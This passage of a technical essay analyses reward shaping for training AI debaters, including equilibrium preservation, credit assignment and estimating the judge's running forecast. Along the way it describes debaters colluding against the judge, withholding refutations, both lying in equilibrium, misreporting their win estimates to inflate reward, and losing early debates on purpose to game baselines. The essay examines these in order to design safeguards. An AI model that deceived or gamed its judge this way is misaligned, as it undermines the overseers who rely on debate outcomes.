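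Grześ used this game to show that a leftover terminal potential can create an equilibrium. Suppose the game ends after two moves and the mismatch state keeps a potential of $M$, while every other state has zero. Without a discount, failing to match is worth $M - 10$. If $M$ is more than 20, neither agent gains by doing anything else, so the worst outcome of the original game becomes an equilibrium. A judge's leftover final estimate can be at most 1, but the reward for winning a debate is also at most 1, so the distortion is not small by comparison.

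Devlin and Kudenko had earlier trained agents on the same game, with 100 runs of 100,000 episodes for each version of the reward. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value for each action in each state and updates it after every move.

| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | Matched in 72% of cases |
| Potentials that rise towards matching | Matched in 100% |
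| Potentials that rise towards mismatching | Matched in 0%, took the safe route instead |
| Bonuses for entering states, largest for mismatching | Failed to match |

The theorem held even for potentials designed to encourage mismatching. Agents trained with these potentials didn't settle on mismatching, but agents trained with bonuses that weren't differences of potentials did. The potentials did determine which of the original equilibria the agents found. Shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as using the potentials as initial value estimates, so it changes what the agents try early on, and each agent's early choices affect what the other learns. Agents trained with the misleading potentials settled after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for agents without shaping, but on an equilibrium worth 9 instead of 10.

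A debate can't go wrong in quite this way, because all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value. Suppose one equilibrium gave A a 60% chance of winning and another gave A 50%. In the first, B can't gain by switching, so A's strategy wins at least 60% of the time against anything B does. In the second, A can't gain by switching, so B's strategy holds A to at most 50% whatever A does. If A and B played these two strategies against each other, A would have to win at least 60% and at most 50% of the time, which is impossible. So whichever equilibrium strategy A learns, no opponent can push A's chance of winning below the game's value. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (2025) uses the same fact for zero-sum games with many states, where all equilibria have the same value from any given state.

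This assumes that the debaters reach an equilibrium, which Devlin and Kudenko say depends on the learning algorithm. In the two-by-two debate, the learners might cycle instead, with A relying on evidence, B learning to attack evidence, A switching to logic, B learning to attack logic, and A switching back. Abboud and Gal saw a related oscillation when agents with a learned shaping reward explored too little, and more exploration reduced it. Their agents were finding paths through a grid, and their shaping reward changed along with the agents, so the result may not carry over to a debate with a fixed judge.

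### Equal win rates without equal honesty

A debate trainer wants an equilibrium in which debaters are honest, but the value of the game doesn't measure honesty. If we add a third row to the table above, in which A relies on fabricated evidence that the judge can't tell from real evidence, its probabilities are again 0.6 and 0.3. In equilibrium, A still relies on logic half the time, and it can divide the other half between real and fabricated evidence in any proportion without changing its win rate. If fabricated evidence tends to raise the judge's estimate one speech earlier, a learner may well discover it first and have no reason to switch to real evidence.

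Kovařík and Carey found a version of this in a simplified model they call feature debate. Each debater names a number between 0 and 1 as the answer, then they take turns revealing true facts. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores that the debaters chose which facts to reveal. Each debater is rewarded for how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than its opponent's answer is. The second speaker has an advantage, so the final belief under best play depends on who goes second. Kovařík and Carey proved that, if the speaking order is random, every answer between the two possible final beliefs is equally good.

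In some debates, even the exact opposite of the true answer has the same average payoff as the truth. Kovařík and Carey give the example of a debate over whether the number of features equal to 1 is odd or even, before a judge who expects nearly all features to be 0. Each time a debater reveals another 1, the judge becomes confident of the opposite answer, so whoever speaks last wins, whichever answer they defend. The judge's estimate would swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 from turn to turn, and the large per-turn rewards would cancel out, giving neither debater a reason to prefer the truth. To detect such cases, they suggest reversing the speaking order and distrusting the debate if the payoffs change a lot.

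In some debates, every equilibrium gives a wrong answer. Suppose a claim is true only if twelve conditions all hold, and they do. The judge gives each condition an even chance, and each debater can reveal ten facts. The debater arguing for the claim can establish ten of the conditions while the other reveals irrelevant facts, so the judge ends up giving the claim a probability of 0.25. Under the rules of feature debate, the best answer for both debaters is therefore 0.25, although the correct answer is 1. Shaping with the judge's estimates preserves this equilibrium just as it would preserve an honest one.

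*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) describes a game in which two debaters can both give the wrong answer without arguing. A human chooses between two answers and takes each piece of evidence at face value, without asking why a debater selected it. The debaters name their answers in turn and argue only if they disagree. Each wants the human to choose its answer, and also cares slightly about the human being right. If the truth is harder to support with evidence than the falsehood, both debaters lie. The second debater would beat a truthful first debater by lying, so the first one lies, and the second then does better by agreeing than by defending the truth and losing. This game is not strictly zero-sum, but the theorems still cover it, so correctly applied shaping wouldn't change the outcome. Adding a third debater would, since in Sornwanee's model an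 odd number of debaters all tell the truth under the same conditions.

Honest equilibria therefore have to come from the rules of the debate and the quality of the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) includes this in its definition of success, which requires that every equilibrium of the game, not just one, lead the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly.

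Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a protocol with a stronger guarantee. Alice splits a claim into sub-claims. Bob can then show that her argument would fail if a few of them were wrong, in which case she loses, or he can pick one sub-claim to debate next. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support her, when fewer than half do. She must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one of these by picking at random from those she counts as support. Repeating the debate raises that chance. If she instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, Bob can object that a single error would overturn her conclusion.

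Honest play is a dominant strategy in this protocol, meaning a debater does best by being honest whatever the opponent does. The earlier prover-estimator protocol guarantees only that Bob has a winning reply to each of Alice's dishonest strategies, and that reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable with dominant strategies. Shaping preserves dominance, as it does equilibria, because $p_0$ cancels from every comparison between two strategies against the same opponent. This protocol still needs a judge who answers the last and simplest sub-claim correctly.

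## Dividing the change between alternating speakers

The equilibrium guarantee requires each debater's reward to include the changes its opponent causes in the judge's estimate. Own-turn credit, a simpler reading of "per-turn reward", breaks this guarantee in debate because it rewards each debater only for the changes its own speeches cause. It can seem fair, since A doesn't write B's speeches, and *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used it to train players who discuss which of them is an impostor.

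### A bold claim and a modest one

Suppose A makes a claim, B replies and the debate ends. A's payoff is $p_2$, the judge's final probability that A wins, and B's is $1 - p_2$. In an example with invented numbers, a bold claim by A moves the estimate from 0.50 to 0.90, but B's refutation then lowers it to 0.45. A modest claim moves the estimate from 0.50 to 0.60, and B's reply lowers it only to 0.55.

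| | Bold claim | Modest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the start, after A, after B | 0.50, 0.90, 0.45 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.55 |
| A's payoff plus own-turn credit | 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85 | 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.65 |
| B's payoff plus own-turn credit | 0.55 + 0.45 = 1.00 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 |
| Both debaters together | 1.85 | 1.15 |

The modest claim leaves A with a higher final win-probability estimate, but the bold one earns A more credit. Over a whole debate, A's credit for its own turns equals the overall change in the estimate plus the total amount by which B's speeches lowered it. For the bold claim, that is −0.05 + 0.45 = 0.40. A therefore gets extra credit for any drop in the estimate that B's replies cause, which encourages A to make claims that impress the judge only until B answers them.

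Setting the terminal potential to zero makes the problem worse. It subtracts the final estimate from A's total, which leaves 0.40 for the bold claim and 0.10 for the modest one, so A prefers the bold claim more strongly.

The distortion arises because the judge doesn't anticipate B's likely replies. A judge who did would not have raised the estimate to 0.90 on a claim that B could refute. If every estimate accurately forecast the outcome, given how B actually argues, the changes on B's turns would average zero and own-turn credit would do no harm on average. But debate is meant for judges who are weaker than the debaters, and such judges are unlikely to foresee replies that well.

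### One model on both sides

If the debaters' payoffs always add up to the same total, nothing can raise both at once. With own-turn credit, the total is 1 plus the gains each debater makes on its own turns, so both benefit when the judge's estimate swings sharply toward whoever is speaking.

In a longer debate, this can give a debater a reason to withhold its strongest argument. Suppose A's opening again moves the estimate to 0.90, and each side has two speeches. B has a decisive refutation that moves the estimate to 0.10 and leaves A with no answer. B also has a weaker refutation that moves it to 0.20, but A can then bring it back to 0.90, and B can return it to 0.20. Adding B's final win probability to the gains from its speeches, the decisive refutation earns B 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70, while the weaker one earns 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.70 = 2.20. A's total also rises, from 0.50 to 1.30, so both debaters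 earn more when B withholds the decisive refutation.

This matters especially when one model plays both sides, as in Kenton and colleagues' training run, where each batch contained debates with the model in either role and all of them updated the same weights. If the payoffs sum to 1, the model's average reward across its two roles is 0.5 however it argues. With own-turn credit, the average is 0.925 after the bold claim and 0.575 after the modest one, so training in both roles reinforces habits that produce swings in the judge's estimate.

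*Breaking the Impasse* (2026) also trains one model as both players. It subtracts each role's average reward from that role's rewards, because one role may have a built-in advantage, such as moving first. This corrects for a fixed advantage but wouldn't remove the incentive for swings, since both roles would still earn above-average rewards in a debate with large swings.

Toy experiments in *MAPoRL* (2025) suggest that agents trained together find such mutual gains, which in a debate would come from colluding against the judge. Two agents that learned at the same time, over 10 or 20 turns, became more collaborative. An agent that learned against a fixed partner tended to avoid collaborating, even when the partner collaborated 50% to 70% of the time. The payoffs were designed to reward collaboration, so these experiments show only that agents trained together can find a shared gain when one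 exists.

### Charging each debater for the reply

The repair is to measure the change from one of a debater's turns to its next, which includes the opponent's reply. A's reward for a speech is the estimate just before A speaks again minus the estimate just before the speech. For A's last speech, the payoff replaces the later estimate. This is whole-path credit, because every change in the estimate counts for or against each debater, whoever caused it. The theorem of Lu and colleagues has the same form, with each player's shaping reward applying to every state transition, including those other players cause.

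In the example, A now earns 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 for the bold claim and 0.55 − 0.50 = +0.05 for the modest one. The 0.90 that made the bold claim attractive no longer appears in A's reward. B's totals are 1.05 after the bold claim and 0.95 after the modest one, so the two debaters' totals sum to 1 in both cases. In the longer debate, the decisive refutation now earns B 1.40 and the weaker one 1.30.

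These totals for B include the change made by A's opening, which comes before B's first turn, so the trainer has to add that change to B's first reward. Leaving it out wouldn't change B's best replies, since B can't affect A's opening, but the two totals would again add up to more after a bold claim than after a modest one.

*PettingZoo*, a standard library of games for training several agents, already gives each agent the total reward it has received since it last acted, according to its *Basic Usage* page. Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) point out that the other agents are part of the environment from any one agent's point of view, so an agent's reward is complete only after they have acted. A trainer who records every change in the judge's estimate for both debaters therefore gets whole-path credit, while a trainer who records each change only for the speaker still gets own-turn credit.

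Terry and colleagues also report a case in which ignoring the other side's moves helped. Eight pursuers tried to surround 30 evaders, which moved at random before the program checked for captures. Checking before the evaders moved raised the trained pursuers' reward by 22% on average with one algorithm and 16% with another, because the evaders' moves only added noise. B's refutation, by contrast, depends on what A claimed, and ignoring the refutation removes A's main reason not to overclaim.

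The drawback of whole-path credit is that A's reward depends on how well B happens to reply. In the vacation debate, Alice's passport objection earned −0.30 because Bob knew about expedited service. Suppose Alice wins whenever Bob doesn't know about it. The objection then earns +0.70 in those debates, and its average reward is positive if Bob fails to answer it in more than 30% of debates. Training would still encourage the objection in that case, but it would need more debates than with own-turn credit, under which the objection always earns +0.50.

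### When both debaters speak at once

In some formats, both debaters write their speeches for a round without seeing each other's. The change in the judge's estimate is then attributed to the round as a whole. Lu and colleagues' theorem covers this case because it allows all players to act at the same time. A receives the whole change and B receives its negative, so the trainer doesn't have to divide the change between their speeches.

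A trainer who still wants to know what each speech contributed could show the judge one speech and then the other, but each speech's measured contribution would depend on the order. Terry and colleagues found a similar problem in the code of a popular game about cleaning a river, where it had gone unnoticed for years. Two agents were supposed to fire their cleaning beams at the same moment, but the program always processed agent 1's beam first. In one arrangement, the beams cleaned both dirty tiles, but when the agents swapped labels, the beams cleaned only one.

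Suppose A makes either the bold or the modest claim while B gives a prepared speech that by itself would lower the estimate to 0.30.

| | Bold claim | Modest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after A's speech alone | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Estimate after B's speech alone | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Estimate after both | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| A's share if the judge reads A first | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| A's share if the judge reads B first | +0.15 | +0.25 |
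| Average of the two orders | +0.275 | +0.175 |

The table assumes that the judge reaches the same final estimate in either order. Language models often don't, because they tend to favor text in a particular position. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model compared all 28 pairs of eight answers to each question in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie in training if the preferred answer changed with the order. A debate trainer with probabilities can average the estimates from the two orders and use the result as the potential after the round.

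Averaging a speech's share over both orders gives its Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result among its contributors. These values always add up to the whole change. For the bold claim, A's speech contributes +0.275 and B's −0.325, for a total change of −0.05.

Another method is to delete one speech and measure how much the estimate changes. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) uses this method in Avalon, a game of hidden teams. The other players voted on a proposed team without seeing the trained model's message, then voted again after reading it. The model's reward depended on the final result and included a bonus for votes that moved its way. Over training, the final vote went the intended way more often for all five models tested.

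In the debate example, deleting A's speech gives A a share of +0.15 for the bold claim and +0.25 for the modest one, the same as when the judge reads A's speech last. Shares calculated this way need not add up to the total change. In the bold debate, deleting B's speech gives B a share of −0.45, so the two shares sum to −0.30 instead of −0.05. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of three workers who together produce 14 units. Measuring each worker's contribution by removing that worker gives 6, 6 and 3, which sum to 15 because the gains from working together are counted more than once.

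The Shapley value distorts incentives if each debater receives only its own share, because half of A's averaged share depends on how its claim looks before the judge has read B's speech. Adding A's payoff to its averaged share gives 0.725 for both claims, so A no longer has a reason to prefer the modest one. With deletion, A's totals are 0.60 for the bold claim and 0.80 for the modest one. Deletion preserves this ranking because it subtracts the estimate without A's speech, which is the same whatever A says. Garrido-Merchán proves that this kind of subtraction preserves the equilibria of a one-round game in which all agents share a payoff, and the same reasoning works for two opponents.

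This division fails when there are several rounds, because A's earlier speeches still affect the estimate made without its current speech. A can make the bold claim in round one, before B has seen it, and receive 0.40. B refutes the claim in round two, but the refutation would have lowered the estimate with or without A's second speech, so it doesn't reduce A's share, and the original problem recurs one round later.

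### Difference rewards that keep the guarantee

In research on teams of agents, an agent's difference reward is the team's result with the agent minus the result without it. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combines this reward with potential-based shaping in two ways. Counterfactual as Potential (CaP) keeps the team's reward and uses the result without the agent as that agent's potential. It preserves the equilibria of the original game, provided the final potential is zero. Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping (DRiP) replaces the team's reward with the difference reward and adds shaping from a potential the designer chooses. It preserves only the equilibria of the game with difference rewards, which can differ from those of the original.

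DRiP performed best in their experiments despite its weaker guarantee. In one experiment, 100 agents chose among five sections of a beach, each most enjoyable with seven people on it. When agents made only one move, DRiP settled 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. CaP did better than the unshaped team reward but worse than DRiP. Devlin and colleagues recommend CaP when an application needs the guarantee and DRiP otherwise. Their agents shared a goal, and anything that raised an agent's difference reward also raised the team's result, so the agents had little to exploit. The guarantee is more important in debate because debaters have opposing goals.

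However, CaP is poorly suited to a debate in which the speakers take turns. A's potential would be the judge's estimate for a transcript without A's speeches, which doesn't change when A speaks. All of A's shaping rewards before the end would therefore depend on how the judge rates B's speeches without seeing A's. Using the judge's running estimate for the full transcript as the potential gives the same guarantee, and that estimate changes in response to what A says.

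### Adding up the logged rewards

A trainer can check logged debates for these mistakes. Without discounting, each debater's rewards must sum to its payoff minus a constant fixed before the first speech. The constant is $p_0$ for A and, if B's potential is set to $-p_t$, $-p_0$ for B. Own-turn credit fails this test because A's total reward exceeds its payoff by 0.40 after the bold claim but by only 0.10 after the modest one. Whole-path credit passes because A's total reward is 0.50 below its payoff after either claim.

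Baseball statisticians use the same accounting. In *Beyond Player Win Average*, Thress (2012) credits the players responsible for each increase in their team's probability of winning and subtracts the same amount from their opponents. If the teams start out even, the winning team's changes always sum to +0.5 and the losing team's to −0.5. Gains alone have no fixed total. The winners of an average game accumulate about 1.9 in gains and 1.4 in losses, and Thress notes that some teams gain 2 in a victory while others gain 6 in a defeat.

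The trainer should check each debater's total separately. If the final estimate is left in A's total by mistake, B's total falls by the same amount, so the two still sum to 1 and checking only their sum would miss the error. The payoff must also include any penalties in the original reward. Kenton and colleagues replace a player's entire reward with −1 if its output lacks a valid reasoning section. With $p_0 = 0.5$, applying this rule after adding the shaping rewards would make A's total −1 instead of −1.5. A formatting failure would then lower A's total by only 0.5 more than losing the debate would, instead of 1. Replacing the payoff with −1 before adding the shaping rewards avoids this.

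Some harmless designs fail the test, such as one that doubles the payoff. A faulty design can also pass if it attaches the right rewards to the wrong speeches, since the total stays the same. The trainer can catch this error by also summing the rewards from each of a debater's later speeches to the end of the debate. For A, each sum should equal the payoff minus the estimate just before that speech.

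## Obtaining the judge's running estimate

Potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria of a debate whatever number the trainer uses as $p_t$, but how much the per-turn reward helps depends on what that number measures. Halfway through a debate, "how likely A is to win" could mean at least four different things.

### Four estimates of who is winning

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe the vacation debate just after Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob knows about expedited service in 60% of such debates, and Alice wins 15% of those. She wins 95% of the debates in which he doesn't know about it.

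| Estimate | How the trainer gets it | Value after the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Credence if the debate stopped now | Ask the judge how likely Alice is to be right, given the transcript so far | 0.80 |
| Forecast of the final verdict | Ask the judge how likely it is to rule for Alice after the remaining speeches | 0.65 |
| Average over continuations | Have the debaters finish the debate many times and average the verdicts | 0.47 |
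| Trained predictor | Train a separate model on the verdicts of past debates | 0.50 |

Alice's expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.47. The average over continuations approaches this value as the trainer samples more of them. A trained predictor approximates it as well as its data allow. The judge's forecast also estimates it, but the judge has to guess what Bob knows. The judge's credence measures something else, because it leaves out Bob's reply. Credence and forecast can differ even after the last speech, as with the judge who reports a credence of 0.55 and then always rules for A.

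Continuations are expensive because they require new speeches as well as new verdicts. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment sampled a large tree of them to imitate the effects of debate training without changing any model's weights. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the debater model, which cost about $500, compared with about $3 for judging. Estimating a single $p_t$ takes far fewer calls, but a trainer needs an estimate for every turn of every debate.

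Some training setups already produce part of the running estimate. Kenton and colleagues pick a random turn, keep the speeches before it fixed and sample several alternatives for that turn. When that turn is the critique, all the sampled critiques respond to the same solution, so the solver's average reward across them estimates its chances of winning right after the solution, without further sampling. This gives an estimate only at the point where the samples branch, so estimates for the other turns must come from another source.

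A trained predictor takes little compute to run. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one to predict how much text a language model has left to write. They labelled every position in each sampled text using what actually followed it. A debate predictor could learn the same way. A finished debate of four speeches provides five transcripts, the empty one and one after each speech, and all five are labelled with the verdict.

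Zhang and colleagues warn against giving every sampled text the same total weight regardless of its length. In debate, this matters when the judge chooses when to stop. Suppose that after some opening, half the debates end after two speeches with a win for A, and the other half run to four speeches and A loses. A's chance of winning after the opening is then 0.5. If the trainer divides the weight of each partial transcript by the number of speeches in its debate, the short debates count twice as much at the opening and the predictor learns 0.67. Weighting every partial transcript equally avoids this. The predictor's estimates also depend on the debaters who produced its training data, so they go out of date as the debaters improve.

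### Why a good forecast has no predictable drift

Let $h_t$ be the transcript after speech $t$, and suppose $p_t$ is the true probability that A wins given that transcript and the way both debaters currently argue. The expected value of the next estimate is then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1} \mid h_t] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[z \mid h_{t+1}] \mid h_t\big] = \mathbb{E}[z \mid h_t] = p_t.$$

The next speech may move the estimate a long way, but the expected change is zero, because the estimate should already include any change that could be predicted. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. In the vacation debate, a forecast of 0.47 moves to 0.15 if Bob has the reply and to 0.95 if he doesn't, so its expected value after the speech is still 0.47. The credence of 0.80 moves to the same two values, so it falls by 0.33 on average.

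This property makes the per-turn reward easier to interpret. If the estimate has no drift, the average reward for a turn is zero, and a speech gets a positive reward only if it is better than what that debater usually says at that point. If the estimate drifts, a critic might get a positive reward for almost any critique, because the judge trusted the solution too much before reading one.

A calibrated forecast has no predictable drift as long as each estimate uses all the information behind the previous one. Calibration on each turn separately isn't enough. Suppose the judge gives A a 0.9 chance of winning in half of all debates and 0.1 in the rest, and A wins 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. If the judge then loses track of the opening and says 0.5 in every debate, it is still calibrated, because A wins half of them. But the fall from 0.9 to 0.5 is predictable, and so is the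 rise from 0.1. This could happen with a language model that gives too little weight to the early part of a long transcript.

Trainers can test for drift without knowing which side was right. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line that predicts the change in an estimate from its current value. The slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high estimates tend to rise further and low ones to fall further. A GPT-4o judge rated the beliefs that language models expressed while reasoning alone or debating a copy of themselves. For models reasoning alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject.

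The results for debate were more mixed. The slope was not significantly different from zero in any of 18 combinations on forecasting questions. It was significantly positive in 4 of 18 on contested opinions and in 11 of 18 on whether a conference should accept a paper. On the paper-acceptance questions, a typical significant slope was about 0.18, which would add roughly 0.05 to the expected next change for an estimate 0.3 above average. These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so a trainer would need to rerun them on the judge they plan to use. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites earlier experiments that found a related failure in a much simpler setting, where language models violated the martingale condition on synthetic data such as coin flips.

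The slope can miss the kind of drift that is most likely in debate. If every critique lowers the judge's estimate by 0.2 regardless of its previous value, the slope is zero and the whole effect appears in the intercept. A trainer should therefore also check the average change for each turn separately.

### Stated numbers, token probabilities and votes

The most direct way to get an estimate is to ask the judge for a number. To encourage honest answers in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues scored each human judge by the base-2 logarithm of the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer. A judge who believes A has a 70% chance of being right averages −0.88 by reporting 0.7, but −1.10 by reporting 0.9. The interface showed judges what they would score if A was right and if A was wrong.

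Judges could end the debate on any of their turns and submit their current probabilities, so these numbers were their beliefs given the transcript so far, not forecasts. Judges gave them only once per round, and the researchers showed both speeches together so that judges couldn't guess who was lying from how long each debater took. As a result, we can't tell from the probabilities how much each speech moved the judge. The human judges were right in 84% of debates and fairly well calibrated overall, but too confident when they were nearly certain.

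Arnesen, Rein and Michael wanted a probability from the judge to use as a reward in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, but found that GPT-4-Turbo's stated probabilities were overconfident. They fine-tuned it on human judgments of earlier debates, training it to write out its confidence. However, the best-calibrated numbers came from the probabilities it assigned to the two debaters' names as the next word. These probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 before fine-tuning, but not afterwards.

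Arnesen and colleagues rewarded each speech with the judge's expected confidence at the end of the debate. They estimated this average over possible continuations by playing out individual ones, which made the estimate very noisy. They also tried using the logarithm of the confidence and its logit (the logarithm of the odds) as rewards. Debaters trained on the logarithm and the logit beat a model trained only to imitate debate transcripts 79% and 76% of the time, respectively, but won only 41% and 42% of the time against a debater trained on the confidence itself.

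The comparison concerned rewards for the final level of confidence, so it doesn't directly show which scale makes the best potential. But the plain probability has practical advantages as a potential too. It is on the same scale as a payoff of 1 or 0, whereas the logit stretches differences near 0 and 1. Moving the judge from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the logit by 0.70, while moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it by only 0.41. If all the votes go one way, the logit is infinite.

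By 2026, researchers were using both token probabilities and repeated votes. Arcadia Alignment asked the judge whether a solution was correct, "yes" or "no", and divided the probability of "yes" by the total probability of the two words. This takes a single pass through the model and gives a smooth score, but the judge can't reason in writing before it answers. When they let the judge reason on coding problems, they sampled it eight times and counted votes instead. These changes made little difference to their results, except that solutions became more accurate when there was no critic. They preferred token probabilities for their main experiments because a few votes produce many ties. With five votes per solution, for example, many solutions could score five out of five.

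Kenton and colleagues collected eight votes per debate from their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A trainer could poll the judge this way after every speech, but the share of votes for debater A would not measure the judge's credence that A is right. If the judge reads a transcript eight times, thinks each time that A is 60% likely to be right, and rules for the likelier side, A gets all eight votes. The vote share estimates how often the judge would rule for A if the debate stopped now. It is on the same scale as the payoff Kenton and colleagues use, but it doesn't account for the speeches still to come.

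The trainer can also combine the two methods by sampling several pieces of written reasoning, reading the probability of each verdict at the end of each one, and averaging these probabilities. The result has the same expected value as counting votes and is never noisier. The improvement is small if the reasoning has already settled the verdict, since each probability will be close to 0 or 1.

### How many votes a small change needs

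If the judge rules for A with probability $p$, the average of $n$ independent votes has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With eight votes and $p = 0.5$, this is 0.18. The per-turn reward is the difference between two such averages, so the variances add and its standard deviation is 0.25. A speech that raises A's chances by 0.10 would often appear to lower them.

To reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 0.05, the trainer needs 200 votes per state, since $2 \times 0.25 / n = 0.0025$ gives $n = 200$. When the judge is less evenly divided, with $p = 0.9$, 72 votes are enough. In a debate with a solution, a critique and a rebuttal, the trainer can fix the opening estimate at 0.5 and doesn't need one after the rebuttal. The remaining two states still require 400 votes in total, compared with eight for the verdict.

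The trainer doesn't necessarily need this precision in every debate. The noise averages zero, so the learning algorithm can also average it out over many debates. The trainer can therefore spend compute on either more votes or more speeches. Votes can take much less compute than speeches, as they did in Arcadia Alignment's experiments, although that judge wrote only one word. Token probabilities from a single pass have no sampling noise, but they may be wrong in the same direction every time, and more samples don't fix that.

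Noisy votes also distort the test for drift. An estimate that is high partly by luck will tend to be lower the next time, even if the judge's true probability hasn't changed. If true probabilities average 0.5 across debates with a standard deviation of 0.25, using eight votes per state produces a slope of −0.27 even with a perfect judge. This is steeper than any slope He and colleagues found for debate, and most of those had the opposite sign. The trainer can avoid this distortion by using one set of votes to compute the change and a separate set for the current value.

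### One stored estimate per state

If the trainer stores each estimate and uses it in both rewards that depend on it, the estimate's noise cancels in the total. Suppose the estimate of A's win probability after the solution, based on eight votes, is 0.75 when the true figure is 0.60. A's reward for the solution is then 0.15 too high, and A's reward for the critique turn is 0.15 too low. A's total reward for the debate is still exactly the payoff minus the opening estimate.

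Polling the judge afresh for each reward means estimating the state between two speeches twice, and the chance difference between those estimates stays in the total reward. In the debate with three speeches, using eight fresh votes each time adds a variance of 0.0625 for each of the two states between speeches, or 0.125 altogether. A win-or-lose verdict at even odds has a variance of 0.25, so fresh polling raises the variance of the total by half.

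Fresh polling doesn't change the equilibria, because the errors average zero. But it takes twice as many votes, and a trainer who can collect that many would do better to pool all 16 into one stored estimate per state. Storing also keeps the logged rewards easy to check, since each debater's total should then match its payoff minus the constant in every debate, not just on average.

### Why the debaters shouldn't supply the forecast

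Debaters' own estimates of who is winning may be unreliable, even though debaters know more than the judge, including what they plan to say next. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten language models held 60 three-round debates. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning. If both debaters are well calibrated, their stated chances should average 50%.

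| Condition | Average after the opening speech | Average after the final speech |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, told that the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

When two different models debated, both gave themselves at least a 75% chance of winning in 61.7% of debates. The rise in their confidence during the debate is worse for a per-turn reward than their high starting estimates. A constant excess would cancel when the trainer took differences between turns, but rising confidence would give both debaters gains over the debate even though only one could be getting closer to winning. Telling the models the odds corrected their starting estimates but didn't stop the rise. Prasad and Nguyen tested models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may judge their chances better.

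Even a well-calibrated debater would have an incentive to misreport its own estimates. A debater's total reward is its payoff minus the opening estimate, so it could raise its total by reporting an opening estimate of zero. Later reports would cancel from the total, but an algorithm that credits each speech only with the immediate change in the estimate would reward the debater for reporting a higher number after every speech.

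### Estimates that change during training

A trainer may want to update the source of the estimates as training goes on, by refitting a predictor to recent debates or teaching the judge from new human labels. The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it to potentials that change over time, with the reward

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t),$$

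where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the learner reached each state. Storing one estimate per state meets this condition.

They tested the extension with potentials that never settled. An agent had to find a 41-step route through a maze, and each state it entered got a new random potential between 0 and 50. The agent still learned the best route, although it took longer than without shaping. In a version of the coordination game with the safe and risky routes, agents with random potentials converged only to equilibria of the original game. They found the best equilibrium more often than agents without shaping, which found it less than 10% of the time. Random potentials contain no information about the task, so these experiments are hard tests of the guarantee but don't measure how much a good changing estimate would help.

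Recent papers disagree about whether the guarantee holds when the potential changes during training. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, rely on the 2012 result. They improve their potential throughout training using a small model's comparisons of images, and set it to zero in terminal states. Zhang and colleagues write that the standard guarantee "no longer applies directly" if the potential changes together with the policy, and recommend training the potential first and then freezing it. Bahrpeyma accepts the 2012 theorem for potentials that follow a schedule set in advance, but argues that researchers shouldn't claim invariance in the original task when the potential depends on the learner's parameters or policy.

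If the trainer refits a predictor on debater A's record and A has been winning, the opening estimate might rise from 0.5 to 0.7. A's total reward for a win, which is the payoff of 1 minus the opening estimate, would then fall from 0.5 to 0.3. A learner that maximized its reward over the whole training run could therefore gain by losing some early debates to keep later opening estimates low. Debate training normally maximizes reward within each debate, where the opening estimate is already fixed, so this incentive doesn't arise. Fixing the opening estimate at 0.5 throughout training removes the incentive even for such a learner, because A's total is then the payoff minus 0.5 regardless of how the later estimates change.

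Zhang and colleagues' advice still has a practical basis. If the estimates keep changing, the same speech can receive a reward of +0.20 early in training and +0.05 later, and any part of the learner that predicts rewards has to keep adjusting. As Bahrpeyma points out, the theorem concerns which policies are best and doesn't cover how well a learner adapts to such changes.

Reusing old debates requires more care. Müller and Kudenko recompute the shaping rewards for all their stored experience when they update their potential. Bahrpeyma considers this sound at any given moment if both terms of each difference come from the same new potential, since that is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential. Updating only one term is a mistake. Suppose the old predictor gave A 0.40 after the critique and the new one gives 0.35. If the trainer adds 0.35 for arriving at that transcript but still subtracts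 0.40 for leaving it, A's total includes an extra −0.05 that depends on what the debaters said.

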